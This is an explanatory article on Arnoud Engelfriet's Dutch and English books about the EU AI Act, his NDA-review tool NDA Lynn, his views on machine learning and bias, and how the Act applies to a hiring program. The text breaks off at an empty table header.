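# Arnoud Engelfriet's Dutch books on AI, algorithms and the law

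## The author, the books and their intended readers

Arnoud Engelfriet (born 1974) is a Dutch IT lawyer and European patent attorney who writes handbooks on technology law. Since 2024 he has published two main works on the European Union's rules for artificial intelligence: a compliance handbook, *AI and Algorithms*, and an article-by-article commentary, *The Annotated AI Act*. ICTRecht, the Amsterdam legal consultancy in which he is a partner, publishes both. The full texts are mostly not online, so readers without a copy have to judge the books by publishers' descriptions, contents lists and booksellers' records.

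The AI Act, in Dutch the *AI-verordening*, is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI. It was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers all sectors and in most cases applies alongside older law such as data protection, as Bensoussan explains in *The European AI Act* (2025). In justifying the Act, the European Commission says that most AI systems carry little or no risk, but that people cannot always find out why a system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, may then struggle to show that the treatment was unfair. The Act therefore sorts systems by risk. It bans some uses and permits high-risk AI systems only under strict requirements.

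### From computer science to IT law

Engelfriet holds two Dutch academic titles, *mr.* for a law degree and *ir.* for an engineering one. In the fullest biography, published alongside his *AI and Algorithms*, his American publisher Technics Publications mentions a computer science background and a liking for problems that are both technical and legal, such as open source software and machine learning (building a model by finding patterns in examples instead of writing its rules by hand). According to Wristers, a Dutch bookseller for business customers, he has worked on internet law since 1993, which means he started at 18 or 19, and has blogged about it daily since 2007. The blog is called Ius Mentis, which is also the imprint ICTRecht uses for his books.

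Engelfriet is Chief Knowledge Officer at ICTRecht, where he also founded and directs the firm's training arm, the ICTRecht Academy. He teaches part-time at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and contributes to *Tijdschrift voor Internetrecht*, a journal of internet law. He co-founded the legal technology company JuriBlox and, according to The Next Web's *All Articles By Arnoud Engelfriet*, built NDA Lynn, a program that reads non-disclosure agreements.

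Technics credits Engelfriet with more than a dozen "best-selling" books on IT and law but gives no sales figures. The books themselves are easy to verify. Wristers sells his handbook on IT contracts and two books on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to *Books*, the catalogue of the publisher ICTRecht, the GDPR handbook offers templates and step-by-step plans, while the GDPR commentary goes through the law article by article. Engelfriet has split his writing on the AI Act in the same way, apparently following the pattern of the GDPR books.

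### The titles and editions

Wristers supplies most of the dates and page counts for the editions that ICTRecht publishes. Blank spots remain, mainly on the Dutch side.

| Title | Kind of book | Language | Published | Pages | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and algorithms*, first edition | Compliance handbook | English | 2 January 2024 | 350 | Ius Mentis (ICTRecht) |
| *AI and Algorithms*, US edition | Compliance handbook | English | May 2024 | Unconfirmed | Technics Publications |
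| *AI and Algorithms*, 2025/26, with Machiel Takens | Compliance handbook | English | 21 October 2025 | 301 | Ius Mentis (ICTRecht) |
| *AI & Algoritmen: wet en ethiek in de praktijk* | Compliance handbook | Dutch | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| *The Annotated AI Act*, first edition | Article-by-article commentary | English | 2 August 2024 | 417 | ICTRecht |
| *The Annotated AI Act*, 2025/26 | Article-by-article commentary | English | 1 October 2025 | 450 | Ius Mentis (ICTRecht) |
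| *De AI Act* | Probably the same commentary | Probably Dutch | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| *Van artificial intelligence tot zoekfunctie* | Unconfirmed | Probably Dutch | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| *ICT en recht* | Unconfirmed | Probably Dutch | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

ICTRecht published Engelfriet's handbook *AI and algorithms* (2024) six months before the EU published the AI Act and seven months before the Act entered into force, so he cannot have worked from the official text. The same is true of the US edition, a paperback that covers the same ten subjects in the same order. Readers who want the law as the EU adopted it in 2024 need the 2025/26 edition, which Wristers describes as fully revised for the final Act. Engelfriet wrote it with Machiel Takens, a lawyer at ICTRecht. It is about fifty pages shorter than the first edition, although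 the publisher's description now also mentions general-purpose AI (AI that can perform many different tasks) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

ICTRecht waited for the official text of the AI Act before publishing the commentary. It announced Engelfriet's *The Annotated AI Act* (2024) for July 2024 and took orders in advance. The bookseller's record for that ISBN, in Wristers' *Alle producten Juridische boeken Sale*, gives a publication date of 2 August, the day after the Act entered into force. The second edition, Engelfriet's *The Annotated AI Act Edition 2025/26* (2025), is 33 pages longer. Its contents list runs from Article 1 to Article 113, continues through thirteen annexes and ends with an index, a glossary and a table linking the articles to the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. The book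 is a reference work in which a lawyer can look up a single provision.

All five editions with a known date are in English, even though Engelfriet built his name on a Dutch blog. There is also a Dutch edition of the handbook. ICTRecht's *Opleiding tot Certified AI Compliance Officer (CAICO®)*, a Dutch-language brochure for the Belgian market, gives both *AI & Algorithms* and *AI & Algoritmen: wet en ethiek in de praktijk* ("AI and algorithms: law and ethics in practice") as titles of a single course book. The Dutch version probably followed the English one. ICTRecht's *Opleiding tot AI Compliance Officer* (2023) shows that the firm still supplied the English book for the Dutch-language course that began in January 2024. It is unclear whether the Dutch text is a straight translation.

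The case for *De AI Act* is weaker. Wristers offers the commentary in an "NL" and an "EN" version, each at €99, and separately lists a book by Engelfriet called *De AI Act* at the same price. *De AI Act* is probably the Dutch commentary, but this is an inference from the price and title, and booksellers do get languages wrong. Boekhandel Douwes, a bookshop in The Hague, labels Engelfriet's *AI and algorithms* as Dutch, although its ISBN belongs to the English book of 2024. ICTRecht's own shop adds to the confusion by listing that same English edition with price details in Dutch.

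Wristers lists two more books under Engelfriet's name, *Van artificial intelligence tot zoekfunctie* ("From artificial intelligence to search function") at €46.50 and *ICT en recht* ("ICT and law") at €69.76. Both titles are Dutch, so the texts presumably are too. The first title runs from A to Z, which might mean the book is an alphabetical guide to technical terms, but this is only a guess. Without a date or a contents list, it is impossible to say how much either book has to do with AI.

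### Whom the books are for

ICTRecht addressed its description of the first handbook to legal professionals, compliance officers (who check that an organisation follows the rules) and product managers who decide what an AI product should do. It promised help with applying Europe's legal rules and ethical guidelines when designing, deploying and overseeing AI. The handbook is also the closest to a general introduction among the books whose contents are known. According to the contents list of Engelfriet's *AI and algorithms* (2024), the first chapter covers the history of AI, the call for ethics and regulation, and the problem of defining AI. He doesn't turn to the AI Act until the second chapter.

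The publisher aimed the 2025/26 edition at a wider readership. The description still opens with the same three groups, but the list of ideal readers now includes machine learning engineers, policy makers who want a strategic view, and people preparing for a certificate in AI governance. The publisher also promises more practical results, with flowcharts and checklists, whereas the first description focused on dissecting the Act into its parts and understanding how they interact. Two plausible reasons for the changes are that organisations had a final law to comply with by October 2025 and that engineers are a larger market than lawyers.

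The commentary is aimed at a narrower core readership than the handbook. In the 2024 announcement, ICTRecht recommended it only to legal professionals. For the second edition, the publisher names attorneys, in-house counsel and judges first, then academics, compliance professionals and policy makers. It also advertises 168 literature references, which matter to someone writing a legal opinion or a paper but hardly to a product manager. The commentary costs €99 in hardback, about twice as much as the handbook, which sells for €49.95 in paperback. These details show only which readers the publisher hopes for, as ICTRecht gives no figures on who buys the books.

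### CAICO and the business around the books

The handbook is also a textbook for the Certified AI Compliance Officer (CAICO) course. ICTRecht sells the course and the title, and Engelfriet is the principal lecturer. The title is a private one; none of the AI Act's 113 article headings mentions such an officer. The course and the handbook appeared together in January 2024. ICTRecht published the book on 2 January and held the first training day of that month's course on 16 January, with Engelfriet and his later co-author Takens among the main lecturers. The firm then called the book "key study material". In a 2026 brochure, *Certified AI Compliance Officer (CAICO®) Course*, it says the book was "written specifically for this program".

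The course consists of online lessons, three training days and a multiple-choice exam on the entire textbook and the online material. Candidates may consult anything during the exam except other people and AI tools. ICTRecht asks for no prior knowledge. For the 2024 course, it listed lawyers, notaries, privacy officers, auditors, security officers and compliance officers as suitable participants. It has since added developers, data scientists and project managers, a shift similar to the one in the handbook's readership.

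The book costs much less than the course it comes with. According to ICTRecht's *About the course*, the course cost €2,950 before tax in early 2024 and now costs €3,700, including the book. ICTRecht also reports there that it has trained more than 1,400 people. In 2024, holders of the title paid no administration fee. Since 1 May 2026, to keep the title, they have had to stay on an active register, earn at least 16 points of continuing education a year and pay an annual contribution. The course fee covers the first year's contribution, and ICTRecht lists the rate as €149 for 2026 and €229 from 2027. It sells a set of webinars and readings worth 14 of those points for €575. It also offers study days on the AI Act at €975 and a half-day on working with ChatGPT and Copilot in legal practice at €775.

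ICTRecht publishes the books, writes the descriptions that booksellers copy, examines people on the handbook and advises organisations on the law that the handbook explains. Engelfriet is a partner in the firm. Participants in the 2024 course received a 10% discount, up to €500, on their next quotation from the firm's consultants. The firm earns more when organisations see the AI Act as difficult, and words like "indispensable" and "authoritative" in its descriptions are advertising. This is no evidence that Engelfriet gets the law wrong, and a handbook on compliance probably benefits from an author who advises clients. The outside check on the course is CCLTE, a foundation that ICTRecht calls independent. CCLTE awards the title and, according to ICTRecht, developed the content and learning objectives with experts from the field.

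The title has some use outside the firm. The Belgian AI company ML6 offered the course with ICTRecht in Ghent in early 2026, as advertised in ML6's *CAICO® certification*. Utrecht University's *AI Compliance*, a guide to the rules for AI on campus, has a heading for the faculties' Certified AI Compliance Officers.

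## How he explains machine learning to lawyers

Lawyers first need to understand how machine learning differs from ordinary programming. In an ordinary program, a person wrote the rules, for example that a contract running longer than five years triggers a warning. The program can be long and tedious to read, but the person who chose a rule can usually explain why. In machine learning, the rules come from patterns in examples, so there is nobody to ask for the reason behind a rule. Much of what Engelfriet tells lawyers about AI concerns the consequences of this difference.

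Engelfriet probably explains machine learning in the handbook's opening chapter, titled "Exploring the AI Landscape" in the US edition. Outside the books, he has explained it in columns for the Dutch legal news site Advocatie, in his accounts of NDA Lynn, and in a study of language models that he co-wrote in 2025. It is unclear whether the handbook explains it the same way.

### AI as a promise

In a column looking ahead to 2019, Engelfriet wrote that nobody had ever agreed on what AI is. His "somewhat cynical" summary was that AI is almost by definition a hype, a promise about what will soon be possible. Once a computer can do the thing, people lose their fascination and call it an algorithm, a software trick that does some sums. This summary warns lawyers that they can learn very little from the label "AI" about what they are buying, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a law applies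 to a product. He uses "algorithm" here in its dismissive everyday sense. The procedure that trains a model is also an algorithm, and in the same column he attributes the breakthroughs of the preceding years to new algorithms, faster hardware and more memory.

To keep readers from imagining that computers have minds, Engelfriet borrows a comparison from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. In Engelfriet's view, computers reach conclusions differently from people, by using statistics, and their conclusions are sometimes better. He describes deep learning as recognising patterns in stages, with a learning process modelled on brain cells (a loose analogy), but says it still comes down to searching large amounts of data for connections and turning them into general rules.

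### NDA Lynn, step by step

NDA Lynn illustrates this with a legal text. Engelfriet created it with his ICTRecht colleague Steven Ras and launched it in 2017, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Dutch AI Start-Up, NDA Lynn, Seeks To Crack Everyday Doc Review*. Businesspeople often sign NDAs but seldom pay a lawyer to read them. In The Next Web's *This AI checks NDAs for free* (2018), he explained that people who can't afford to have every NDA checked only need to know which ones a professional should look at.

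Engelfriet started with 300 NDAs from his own archive, about 10,000 sentences, and labelled the sentences by hand. BigML, an online machine learning service, turned them into models. In a 2018 guest post for BigML, *Getting the NDA out of the Way with Machine Learning*, he calls that step a short point-and-click exercise. Most of the work was in the labelling. BigML introduces him in the post as the author of a paper on the project, "Creating an Artificial Intelligence for NDA Evaluation".

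A user of Lynn uploads an NDA and indicates whether they are providing information, getting it, or both. The program extracts the text and passes each sentence to a model that assigns it to one of more than twenty topics, such as the purpose of the NDA, the duration of confidentiality or the security obligations. The program treats sentences on the same topic as one clause. Each topic has its own model for grading the clause, which might grade a security clause as strict, relaxed or intermediate. The program then uses a lookup table to turn the grade and the user's answer into a recommendation.

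This example is invented and is not real output from Lynn. A clause reads, "The recipient shall protect the information with such care as it considers appropriate." The topic model classifies it as a security obligation because its wording most resembles sentences with that label. The grading model for security clauses then places it among the relaxed ones. A lawyer would call the clause relaxed because the recipient sets its own standard, but the model grades it only by resemblance. If the user is providing the information, the table returns a warning, since the information could reach the wrong people without any breach of the clause. The same wording is convenient for a user who is only receiving information.

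The lookup table is a written rule that lawyers can read and disagree with, and that customers of the business edition can change. The grade "relaxed" is based on similarity to clauses that one lawyer had graded earlier, not on a written rule. Engelfriet acknowledged to The Next Web that the model reflected his own aversion to certain clauses. Some companies don't mind an NDA that lasts forever, and he had just released a version that they could adapt to their own preferences.

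Artificial Lawyer reported early test results of 87.21% accuracy, 88.24% precision and 82.85% recall. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right. At these averages, about 12 of every 100 sentences it labelled as security sentences, for example, would be about something else. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, so it would miss about 17 of every 100 actual security sentences. Lynn had reviewed more than 900 NDAs by then, and about 90% of users let the system learn from their documents in return for free use. In his guest post, written when the dataset had passed 1,200 NDAs, Engelfriet reported 94% accuracy in sorting sentences and an average well over 90% in grading clauses. He puts a typical NDA at 30 to 60 sentences, so 94% accuracy means about two to four misfiled sentences in each document.

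A program of this kind should err towards false alarms, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary legal check, while a missed problem may expose the user's trade secret. Engelfriet told Artificial Lawyer that Lynn could in theory reject an acceptable clause, but that it had never approved one that was clearly unusual. His word is the only evidence for this, and "clearly unusual" excludes the subtle traps that a businessperson would also miss.

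The Next Web compared Lynn's latest score at the time, 94.8%, with the 85% that human lawyers averaged in a study by LawGeex, a competitor. The two scores come from different tests, so the comparison would be poor even if both were exact. Lynn's score is also close to the one Engelfriet gave for sorting sentences by topic, which is much easier than judging whether to sign.

### From correlation to missing reasons

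Lynn also made a mistake that illustrates Engelfriet's argument about bias. It kept marking NDAs under California law as too strict, even quite permissive ones, because the archive he used as training data happened to contain a disproportionate number of strict Californian NDAs. The model had found a real pattern in the examples, but that pattern was no reason to object to a new Californian contract.

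In a column on bias, Engelfriet applies the same point to decisions about people. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A model draws conclusions from things that occur together in its data.
2. The fact that they occur together does not explain why they do, and the model often cannot supply the explanation.
3. A decision about a person needs a reason. "Computer says no" is legally unacceptable, he writes, even where no real explanation exists.
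4. Removing the bias from a model therefore does not by itself make its decisions acceptable.

The third step matters most, and it doesn't apply everywhere. In the column on the AI hype, Engelfriet imagines going through millions of purchases at Albert Heijn, a Dutch supermarket chain, and finding that people who buy frozen meals often buy beer. The shop can profit from recommending beer to the next customer with a ready meal without knowing why the two go together. Similarly, if certain words reliably turn up in junk mail, a spam filter can use them, and nobody has to explain why spammers write that way, as long as users can retrieve messages filtered out by mistake.

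He contrasts this with the case of a woman who applies for a top job. The data link being female with a career that slowed down, for instance because many women began working half days at 34, so the model rules out people with these characteristics. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data doesn't solve the problem, because a computer can infer it from other details, such as a hyphen in the surname. (Dutch women often add their own surname to their husband's with a hyphen.) A company also may not know whether there is a bias to remove, because it would have to know how objectively it chose its managers in the past.

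The boundary between beer and top jobs is less clear than he suggests. In the bias column, Engelfriet lists patterns that he considers neutral and suitable for AI: whether an application has shortcomings, whether a person resembles a suspect, whether a criminal is active on a network. He says that is simply what criminal behaviour looks like. This is hard to reconcile with his own doubts about company records. Crime data cover only the crime that somebody noticed and recorded, and a person whom a program has matched to a suspect needs to be given a reason at least as much as a rejected applicant does.

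Engelfriet considers having the system produce a decision tree or a list of the relevant factors, then correcting it if a forbidden factor turns up. He grants that this would prevent a good deal of bias. But the list might include the fact that a particular lawyer is pleading, or that the claimant lives in Amstelveen, a town near Amsterdam, as a sign that the case is weak. These two examples of his support step four better than anything else in the column. Neither factor is obviously forbidden, so a filter against discrimination might well leave both in place, yet no judge could give either as a reason in a judgment.

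Another objection, which he considers more fundamental, is that AI is conservative. It compares a case with earlier cases and gives it a similar outcome. This produces consistency, which courts value, but leaves no room for new facts, changed social views or an unusually good plea. He would therefore restrict robot judges to standard work and always let a party raise unusual circumstances before a human judge. He says the big challenge will be picking out the odd cases.

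One could object that people explain their decisions badly too, and Engelfriet partly agrees. An experienced judge also recognises the routine debt collection case, or the claim over a photo with the familiar defence that it was a quotation. But a judge has to write down grounds, and the losing party can attack them on appeal, even if they only rationalise a hunch. The objection does have force where bias is concerned. A company can run a model twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results, which it cannot do with a manager. A model that gives no reasons may therefore be easier to check for discrimination than a person who does. The rejected applicant still gets no reason, however, so Engelfriet's conclusion holds.

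### What machines can do with legal text

In another column, Engelfriet explains how computers read contracts, starting from the premise that legal work only needs to be good enough. He compares it to buying a suit, which most people get off the rack and have the sleeves shortened. He accepts that legal work always differs slightly from case to case, but says many clients don't need the fully tailored version.

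He argues that a program can meet that standard without understanding the text. It can work out when an agreement ends by detecting that a term appears in a list of company names, that some words look like a date, and that the sentence contains terms common in clauses on duration. It might rate a new clause as 87.3% likely to concern liability and 9.3% likely to concern force majeure (events beyond the parties' control). In *Wie een robot als confrere verwacht begrijpt niets van legal tech*, he uses the same reasoning to forecast that technology will make much of lawyers' work irrelevant or a niche instead of taking it over task by task.

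He acknowledges a weakness in bag-of-words analysis, which almost everyone in the field was then using. It counts words and ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "man bites dog" from "dog bites man". He thinks this matters less in contracts because the people who draft them try to write plainly. That seems to underestimate the problem, since "the supplier indemnifies the customer" and "the customer indemnifies the supplier" are both plain and contain the same words, but make different parties liable.

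The other limit is novel clauses. As an experienced lawyer, he still meets clauses that he has to read three times or that regulate something entirely new, and he did not expect computers to cope with those soon. He did think computers were good at flagging odd clauses for a person to check. This is plausible when no category gets a high score. It is less reliable when a strange clause uses familiar words, because the model may then give the wrong category a high score.

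### What still holds for language models

The systems that lawyers mostly use in 2025 and 2026 work differently. Kruisinga and Groenevelt (2025), writing for Dutch lawyers, describe a language model as a type of AI that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and predicts which word or sentence is likely to come next. Users don't have to label 10,000 sentences, but ICTRecht advises them to include one example of the analysis they want in the prompt (few-shot prompting). Hand-labelling is still used in testing. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025), in *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies Like Lawyers?*, introduced a way of labelling legal texts that helps to measure how well language models handle them.

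The publisher's description of the October 2025 handbook, as reproduced by Wristers, does not mention how language models work. *Can you trust AI for legal work?* (Caspers, Engelfriet and colleagues, 2025), an ICTRecht study, is the best source for Engelfriet's recent views. It tested the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini on 75 legal questions across five areas of law and three levels of difficulty, and lawyers scored the answers. The scores are dated, because the tests took place in December 2024 and January 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since.

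Some of the older columns have dated too. Language models take word order into account, so the example of the man and the dog no longer applies to them. They also write clauses, which Lynn's classifiers could not do. Caspers and colleagues got usable first drafts of contract terms from both free and paid versions, although the drafts needed thorough legal review. Engelfriet's remark that computers are not creative now looks much too strong.

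The California problem, however, reappeared on a larger scale. Much of the intellectual property material on the open internet reflects American law, and the study found traces of this in all the answers. Copilot even used the American concept of fair use when asked explicitly about European rules. In employment law, the researchers suspected that the training data mixed old and new legislation, which is close to what Engelfriet meant by calling AI conservative.

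His argument about missing reasons needs the most revision. A language model readily gives reasons in fluent legal prose, but it produces them the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting likely text. In the study, one answer about the dismissal of a sick employee cited a nonexistent Amsterdam Court of Appeal judgment. Others merged parts of different judgments into a norm with no basis in law. Lawyers now have to check that the law behind a reason exists before they can judge whether the reason is good. In ICTRecht's press release on the study, *AI faalt op juridische basiskennis, maar overtreft verwachtingen bij complexe vraagstukken*, Engelfriet's colleague Mark Zijlstra points out that a fake judgment still stands out, but an invented list of legal criteria is much harder to spot.

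In the same press release, Engelfriet says that the systems make strikingly many subtle errors on basic questions and excel at structuring complex material. The study's scores only partly support this. For accuracy, the paid versions average about 7.2 out of 10 on the easy questions and 7.3 on the difficult ones. Without intellectual property, where they did badly on the easy questions, they score higher on easy questions (7.6) than on difficult ones (6.9). Caspers and colleagues also acknowledge that harder intellectual property questions left more room for general explanations that still earned points. The claim about subtle errors is better supported, since even the paid versions kept confusing the termination of a contract with its rescission, which undoes it from the start.

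AI may now be worse at flagging something odd in ordinary use. A model like Lynn's attaches a probability to each label, and a low one is a signal to call a lawyer. A chatbot normally gives no such number, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. The study therefore advises lawyers to verify every source reference, not just a sample, and to use AI to learn which questions to ask. NOvA (2025), the Dutch bar association, also tells lawyers to check quotations, case law and facts by hand. Clients are less careful. According to Mr. Online's *Cliënten weten het vaker beter met AI* (2026), more and more of them arrive with a finished AI-generated document full of mistakes that their lawyer then has to correct.

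## How the books turn the AI Act into practical steps

Before lawyers check a chatbot's citations, someone has to decide whether the organisation may use the system and on what conditions. Engelfriet's handbook covers these questions by theme, while his commentary follows the order of the AI Act.

### Seven requirements, seven chapters

The handbook's themes are older than the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. In 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines that define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. The Act's recitals refer to these guidelines.

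The US edition has one chapter on the technology, one on the Act, seven on separate themes and a closing chapter. The seven themes match the expert group's list, in the same order.

| Expert group's requirement | Handbook chapter | Closest rule in the Act for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 3. Reinforcing Human Agency and Oversight in AI | Article 14 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 4. Robustness, Reliability, and Safeguards | Article 15 |
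| Privacy and data governance | 5. Data Governance and Privacy in AI Systems | Article 10, alongside the GDPR |
| Transparency | 6. Emphasizing Transparency in AI Operations | Article 13 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 7. Fostering Fairness, Diversity, and Non-discrimination | Article 10, on bias in data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 8. Societal and Environmental Implications of AI Systems | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
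| Accountability | 9. Accountability and Redress | Article 17, on quality management |

This structure probably made it easier to publish a handbook before the law was final, since a chapter on human oversight stays useful when legislators renumber the articles. The drawback is that the handbook presents legal duties and voluntary goals together. A compliance officer who treated chapter 8 as equally binding would do more for the environment than the Act requires for a high-risk system. The chapter titles alone do not show how clearly Engelfriet separates the goals from the duties.

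A reader who uses the commentary to learn about human oversight has to combine two articles. Article 14 requires the company that makes a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. ICTRecht announced cross-references for this purpose in Engelfriet's first edition, along with links to the principles of trustworthy AI. Wristers lists an interpretation of every article, a discussion of open issues and connections to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for product safety law, for the second edition. Those connections matter to privacy lawyers because the Act takes many of its mechanisms from product law, and few of them resemble the GDPR's. *De AI Act* presumably follows the same method, if it is the Dutch version of the commentary.

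### The Act's main concepts

Engelfriet covers definitions, risk tiers and related legislation in the handbook's second chapter, according to TechTarget's *What business leaders should know about EU AI Act compliance*, which is based on an interview with him. The explanations here follow the current law, as shown in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

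An AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence its surroundings. *De AI Act*, a factsheet from Engelfriet's firm ICTRecht (not the book of that name), says more simply that an algorithm counts as AI if it derives rules itself. That is close to machine learning but not identical, since the Act also has rules for high-risk systems not trained on data.

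What an organisation must do depends on what the system is for:

- Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.
- A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.
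- Chatbots and systems that generate content come with transparency duties.
- Most other systems face few duties under the Act.

The Act's risk levels overlap, although people often draw them as a pyramid with the bans at the top. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine. AI safety components in cars and aircraft are high-risk, yet most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them directly, because the EU regulates those products through separate laws. General-purpose AI models don't fit the pyramid, because their makers have duties based on what the model can do, whatever customers use it for.

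The provider develops a system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority for non-private purposes. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside inspector.

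### The tools in the 2025/26 handbook

According to the publisher's description, the 2025/26 edition by Engelfriet and Takens includes risk-classification flowcharts, "Use-Case Cards", quality-management checklists and post-market monitoring plans. The flowcharts may resemble artificialintelligenceact.eu's free *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), in which users tick the Annex III areas that apply and then answer whether their system poses a significant risk of harm. A chart like this keeps users from skipping a step, but they still have to judge what "significant" means. At one point in the free chart, unsure users are advised to consult a lawyer.

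The publisher doesn't explain the Use-Case Cards. Presumably each card records one use of AI, with its purpose, its users and the people it affects. That would suit the Act, which classifies systems by intended purpose. For example, a company might use the same language model to write a job advert and to assess the applications, and only the second use is high-risk.

Quality management is easy to turn into a checklist because Article 17 already lists thirteen items, from a compliance strategy to a division of responsibilities among managers and staff. Post-market monitoring means that the provider keeps collecting experience with a system after selling it. The book's monitoring plans are worth comparing with the current law, because the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to replace the harmonised plan with a looser framework and guidance, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains.

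The remaining tools go beyond the Act, which does not require a company to set up an ethics board or run a maturity assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, are also voluntary. They can give a company that operates in both Europe and the US a single way of working, but an ISO certificate does not prove compliance with the Act. Only harmonised European standards referenced in the EU's Official Journal create a legal presumption that a system complies. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) describes those standards as still unfinished.

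### A program that ranks job applicants

This example is invented and comes from neither book. A software company in Utrecht builds a program from records of past hires and sells it under its own name. A furniture wholesaler uses it to rank applicants and decide whom to interview.

The program is an AI system because it inferred from examples how to score new applicants, and its scores influence who gets an interview. ICTRecht's factsheet gives recruitment as an example of such influence. A spreadsheet that awards two points for a forklift licence because the personnel manager chose that rule would probably fall outside the Act.

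It is also high-risk. Annex III covers systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also treats recruitment AI as high-risk. The software company can't use the exception for preparatory tasks if its tool profiles candidates, even though people at the wholesaler make the final choice. Profiling includes automatically evaluating personal data to predict how somebody will perform at work. A tool that only converts CVs to the same layout might qualify for the exception, but its provider would then have to document why.

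The software company is the provider and the wholesaler is the deployer. The wholesaler becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the program or modifies it substantially. It could also become the provider by using a general chatbot to rank the CVs, because under Article 25 anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The wholesaler could then need technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

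The software company must do most of the work. It must manage risks, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and state the program's accuracy in the instructions. It must also design the program so that a person can overrule the ranking. It needs a quality management system, and must assess conformity, register the program, affix the CE mark and keep the documents for ten years. Examining the data for bias is likely to be hardest. Testing for ethnic bias, for example, may require data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects strictly. The new Article 4a allows the company to use such data only where other data won't do, and the company must delete it afterwards.

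The wholesaler must follow the instructions, appoint a competent person to oversee the program, monitor its operation and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the program. As a private company, it doesn't need to assess the impact on fundamental rights, whereas a municipality using the same program would have to. Article 86 of the Act as adopted in 2024 also entitles a rejected applicant to an explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. That answers part of Engelfriet's objection to "computer says no", although explaining the program's role may still not give the applicant a good reason.

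The high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. If the company puts the program on the market before then, the duties apply only once the company significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. ICTRecht gives December 2030 as the deadline for existing high-risk systems in general, but under the amended Act that date applies only to parts of certain large EU IT systems. The GDPR and equal treatment law already apply to the ranking.

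### Trust, innovation and compliance

In the TechTarget interview, Engelfriet says "You cannot really trust a machine", only its designers and operators. (The article wrongly says the term "trustworthy AI" appeared in a first draft of the Act in 2019.) He is right about responsibility. A program can't owe anyone an explanation or pay a fine, and the Act puts every duty on a person or organisation. But trustworthy people also build faulty systems. Engelfriet designed NDA Lynn in good faith, and it still rejected permissive Californian contracts. Testing can also justify trust in a machine. Most passengers rely on a lift because an inspector has tested it, though they know nothing about the people who built it.

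The job applicant has no such inspector. She has to trust the provider's own assessment, and the documents behind it go to the authorities, not to her. In the subtitle of *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung ask whether the law gets beyond "motherhood and apple pie", ideals that nobody would oppose. That doubt is reasonable for a system that its own maker certifies. The Commission may extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses, but until then Engelfriet's remark describes a weakness of the Act as much as a fact about machines.

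He also expects the Act to make innovation slower and a little safer without stopping it. He points to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision. The Act does ban a few practices, but otherwise his forecast is plausible, since the heavy duties fall only on some uses and the Act exempts most research. There is little experience to test the forecast against, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The sandboxes are also late. Member states now have until August 2027 to open one, and ICTRecht noted in July 2026 that the Netherlands had not yet designated a supervisory authority.

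Critics disagree about whether the AI Act is too strict or too lenient. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the law overregulates and that the amendments mainly bought time. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, objects that the EU used "simplification" to delay and soften safeguards. Figures on products that companies postponed or abandoned would do more to settle the disagreement than either complaint.

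Engelfriet's claim that AI compliance is more than data protection is the easiest to defend. Privacy is part of one of the seven requirements. An AI system that controls a water supply can be high-risk without processing personal data, and even in the recruitment example, much of the provider's work concerns accuracy, logging and product documentation. Engelfriet made the claim while explaining why privacy staff take his firm's course, so he also had a commercial reason to make it. Much of what privacy staff already know is still useful, because deployers can reuse parts of a GDPR impact assessment when they assess fundamental rights.

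### What has changed since October 2025

The European Commission presented its "Digital Omnibus" on 19 November 2025, within two months of the latest editions. According to a Dutch government summary on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Commission proposed that the rules for Annex III high-risk uses apply six months after it decided that enough support was available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Euronews (2025) gave that limit as the deadline for high-risk uses such as analysing CVs. Parliament and the Council replaced the moving date with fixed dates. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

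| Subject | Law in October 2025 | Law in December 2026 |
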